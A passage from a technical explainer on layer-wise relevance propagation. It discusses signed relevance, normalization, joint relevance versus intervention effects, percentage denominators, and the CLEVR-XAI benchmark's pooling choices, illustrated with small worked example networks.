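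Signed relevance makes it harder to search for the most relevant combination of neurons. With probabilities, one can drop a partial combination as soon as it scores below the best complete one, because adding neurons can't raise its score. With signed relevance, a weak partial combination can still lead to the best result. Xiong and colleagues note that a greedy search, which chooses the best neuron in one layer and then the best in the next, often misses the highest joint relevance.

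Xiong and colleagues also describe an alternative that divides each walk's relevance equally among its neurons. In the example, each walk has three neurons, so h₁ gets 4/3, h₂ gets −1, x₁ gets 4.5, x₂ gets about −4.17 and the output neuron gets 1/3. These values sum to 1 over the whole network instead of within each layer, and the relevance of h₁ and x₁ together is their sum, 4/3 + 4.5 ≈ 5.83. On VGG-16, however, the heatmaps changed little when they selected different groups of neurons. They think this is because a walk counts even if it passes through only part of the selected group.

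### When normalization works

The framework requires the contributions to each neuron, after any changes the rule makes to them, to have a positive sum. The relevances at the output must also have a positive sum. Each share is then a contribution divided by the sum for its neuron.

Division only requires the sums to be nonzero, but they must be positive for the signs to keep their meaning. If x₁ is 0 in the first example network, the output is −4.5 and h₂ is the only active hidden neuron. Scaling the total to 1 would give h₂ a relevance of 1, although h₂ lowers the output.

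LRP-0 doesn't guarantee these conditions. The contributions to an inactive ReLU neuron without a bias sum to zero or less, but this is harmless because no relevance reaches the neuron. Active neurons can be a problem because Xiong and colleagues leave biases out of the sum. For example, the earlier neuron with contributions of 1 and −3 and a bias of 3 is active, but its contributions sum to −2.

Normalization also removes the effect of ε in LRP-ε. All of a neuron's shares under this rule have the same denominator, which cancels when they are divided by their sum. The result is LRP-0 without biases, including its divisions by small numbers.

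Xiong and colleagues argue that normalization makes relevances comparable across layers. They test this on a recurrent network that reads 100 inputs in sequence, where only the input at step 80 determines the correct class. They use LRP-αβ with α = 1.5 and β = 0, so the shares of each neuron's relevance sum to 1.5. Without normalization, the relevance of the earliest inputs explodes because it passes through the most layers. Eighty extra layers can inflate a score by a factor of 1.5⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁴. With normalization, the input at step 80 gets the highest score.

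This test has no negative shares. With signed relevance, layers can have the same total but very different scales. In the example, x₁ has a relevance of 13.5 out of an absolute mass of 26 at the input, and h₁ has 4 out of 7 in the hidden layer. x₁ therefore accounts for a smaller share of its layer's mass (52%) than h₁ does (57%), even though x₁'s relevance is more than three times as large.

### Comparing joint relevance with interventions

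To check whether joint relevance reflects what a network does, Xiong and colleagues compare it with the effect of removing neurons. For groups A and B in two different layers, they define the joint contribution as

C = f − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(without A and B)

The joint contribution isolates the effect that depends on both groups. For h₁ and x₁ in the example, the output is 1 with both present, −3 without h₁, −4.5 without x₁, and −4.5 without either. The joint contribution is therefore 1 + 3 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 4.

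| Pair | Joint relevance | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and x₁ | 12 | 4 |
| h₁ and x₂ | −8 | −8 |
| h₂ and x₁ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| h₂ and x₂ | −4.5 | −3 |

All the signs agree, and two of the values match exactly. The other two differ because the hidden neuron switches off before the removed input reaches zero. The correlation between the two columns is 0.93.

Xiong and colleagues measured this correlation for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using LRP-0, and for VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet images. For VGG-16, they looked at pairs of channels and pairs of clusters, which are groups of image locations with similar activations.

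| Method | Digits, two hidden layers | Digits, with the input layer | VGG-16 channels | VGG-16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of single LRP relevances | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Effect of removing the whole set | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The correlation of 0.95 is good evidence that signed joint relevance can be informative, since LRP-0 is a fully signed rule. The agreement is much weaker once the input layer is included, and for clusters the lead over simple removal is small. The other three methods aren't designed to isolate interactions, so the comparison favors joint relevance. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size, since multiplying every joint relevance by 100 would leave it unchanged.

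### Percentages depend on the denominator

Reports often give relevance as a percentage. If all scores are non-negative, the denominator is obvious, because the total, the absolute mass and the sum of the positive scores are the same number. For signed maps they differ. These are the percentages for x₁ and x₂ in the first example network:

| Rule | Scores | Share of the total | Share of the absolute mass | Relative to the positive sum |
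|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 13.5, −12.5 | 1,350%, −1,250% | 52%, −48% | 100%, −93% |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 5, −4 | 500%, −400% | 56%, −44% | 100%, −80% |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | 2.52, −1.52 | 252%, −152% | 62%, −38% | 100%, −60% |
| LRP-z+ | 1, 0 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Shares of the total always sum to 100%, but they become very large when the output is close to zero. When the weight of h₂ is −1.99 and the output is 0.02, x₁ receives almost 70,000% of the total, while its share of the absolute mass is 50%, hardly different from before.

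Shares of the absolute mass M always lie between −100% and 100%. They sum to f/M, which measures how much of the relevance remains after positive and negative values cancel. For LRP-0 in the example, this is 1/26, or about 4%. The last column shows the amount of counter-evidence per unit of evidence, but it gives x₁ 100% under every rule.

An input can seem important or unimportant depending on the denominator. In the earlier case where x₂ is slightly above 1.5, the output is about −5.25 and the LRP-0 scores are about 1.5 and −6.75. The share of x₁ is −29% of the total, 18% of the absolute mass and 100% of the positive relevance. The first share is negative only because the positive relevance of x₁ is divided by a negative output.

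When a region contains both signs, one must also choose whether to add its scores with their signs or add their absolute values. Gibaru and Nyiri found 74% of LRP-0's relevance on the animal, but this is a share of absolute values, so it includes evidence against the class. In their comparison of heads and bodies, which used only rules with non-negative shares, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. Such a ratio would be hard to interpret if the body's scores summed to zero or less.

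### Pooling and relevance mass accuracy

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) presents a benchmark with known regions where relevance should fall. It contains 10,000 rendered images of simple three-dimensional objects and questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Almost 40,000 of the questions concern a single object, and that object's pixels are the correct region. The network they explained answered 98.2% of these questions correctly.

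The first measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the sum of the scores inside the region divided by the sum of all scores. The second, relevance rank accuracy, is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, where K is the number of pixels in the region. Mass accuracy stays between 0 and 1 if no score is negative, but negative scores can push it outside that range. In the first example network, LRP-0 would have a mass accuracy of 13.5 if x₁ were the correct region.

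Arras and colleagues therefore first pooled each pixel's three scores, one per color channel, into a single non-negative number. They found no consensus in the literature on how to do this, so they tried ten ways, four of which set negative scores to zero first. For each explanation method and measure, they reported the result from the pooling that worked best. For mass accuracy, this was usually the squared L2 norm, which is the sum of the squared scores, with or without setting negative scores to zero. For rank accuracy, it was always the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value.

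Pooling can change the result a lot. Suppose the object is one pixel with channel scores of 3, −2 and 0, and the background is one pixel with scores of 1, 0 and 0.

| Pooling | Object | Background | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Sum of squares, positive scores only | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Sum of squares | 13 | 1 | 93% |

Squaring favors maps with a few very large scores, whatever their sign, so a mass accuracy of 90% after squaring doesn't mean that 90% of the relevance was on the object.

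With the best settings for each method, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The best version of LRP used LRP-z+ in the hidden layers and the rule for bounded pixel values at the input. LRP-ε "performed very poorly" when used in every layer, but when used only in the last three layers, it was about as good as the best version or slightly worse. So in this test, signed shares harmed performance when used throughout the network but did little harm when limited to the layers near the output.

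Arras and colleagues chose these settings on the same questions they report results for. This favors methods with many settings, but the ranking mostly held when they applied the settings to a set of 100,000 more complex questions. LRP's mass accuracy was still 0.82 with the strictest definition of the correct region.

Because the scores are squared, the benchmark measures where relevance is, not whether its sign is right. Strong negative relevance on the correct object counts as a success. Negative relevance on another object counts as an error, even if the network treated that object as evidence against its answer. LRP-ε's poor result therefore shows that its scores are badly localized, but not that its signs are wrong.

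Arras and colleagues also could not confirm Sixt and colleagues' finding that rules like LRP-z+ produce maps that hardly depend on the upper layers. They suggest that the effect may only dominate in networks much deeper than their 12 layers. But they also vary the question, which changes the network's hidden activations and therefore the LRP-z+ shares. Sixt and colleagues explained different classes for the same image, which leaves the activations unchanged. LRP-z+ maps can therefore highlight the right object for each question and still be similar for two possible answers to the same question.

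### Adding up patches

Faithfulness tests often remove whole patches of an image, because removing single pixels has little effect. A patch's score is usually the sum of its pixels' scores. For the 16×16 patches that Gibaru and Nyiri blurred, this is a sum over 256 pixels. If these scores had equal size and random signs, their sum would typically be about 16 times the size of one score, while the sum of their absolute values would be 256 times that size. Differences in rank between patches could then be mostly due to chance.

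That doesn't make cancellation a mistake. Add a third input x₃ = 1 to the first example network, connected directly to the output with a weight of 2:

f = 4h₁ − 1.5h₂ + 2x₃ = 3

Let {x₁, x₂} be one patch and {x₃} the other. Their signed sums are 1 and 2, and setting each patch to zero lowers the output by exactly its signed sum. Ranking the patches by absolute mass, 26 and 2, would give the wrong order.

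In another network, cancellation hides an important patch. With all three inputs equal to 1, let

h₁ = ReLU(x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(2x₃ − x₁) = 1

f = 4h₁ − 2h₂ = 2

LRP-0 gives the inputs scores of 2, 4 and −4. The patch {x₂, x₃} therefore scores 0 and {x₁} scores 2. But setting either patch to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, because both hidden neurons are inactive without x₂ and x₃.

Neither way of summing the scores is always better, so a patch test evaluates the map and the summing method together. Cancellation within patches helps to explain LRP-0's weak result on VGG-16, so that result might differ with smaller patches or absolute values. Repeating the test with several patch sizes would show how much the cancellation matters.

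### Absolute influence in an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows a network's computation as nodes joined by signed edges, where each edge's weight is one node's contribution to another. A full graph can be too large to read. One way to choose which nodes to keep is to take the absolute value of every weight, then rescale the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. A node's influence on the output is then the sum, over all paths from the node to the output, of the product of the weights along each path.

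Influence calculated this way is always between 0 and 1. For a layered network without biases, this gives the same result as the absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues rejected, which assigns 45% to x₁ and 55% to x₂ in the first example network.

The result also depends on when one takes the absolute values. If one takes them only at the end, from the relevances of whole paths, x₁ gets 13.5/26, or 52%, and x₂ gets 48%, which reverses the order. The difference arises because LRP-0 has amplification factors of 5 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, and rescaling the edges at each node removes these factors.

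Absolute influence discards the sign of each edge, so contributions of 4 and −3 look the same as 4 and 3, although the first pair sums to 1 and the second to 7. Paths of opposite signs also add up instead of canceling. In the earlier variant where f = 4h₁ − 2h₂ = 2 and x₂ has zero relevance under LRP-0, x₂ has an absolute influence of 89% and x₁ has 11%. Removing either input lowers the output from 2 to 0, so absolute influence correctly shows that x₂ matters but greatly understates x₁.

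One can select nodes by absolute influence and then draw the remaining edges with their original signs, but the edges into a node may no longer add up to its value. In the first example network, dropping h₂, the less influential hidden neuron, would leave a single contribution of 4 to an output of 1.
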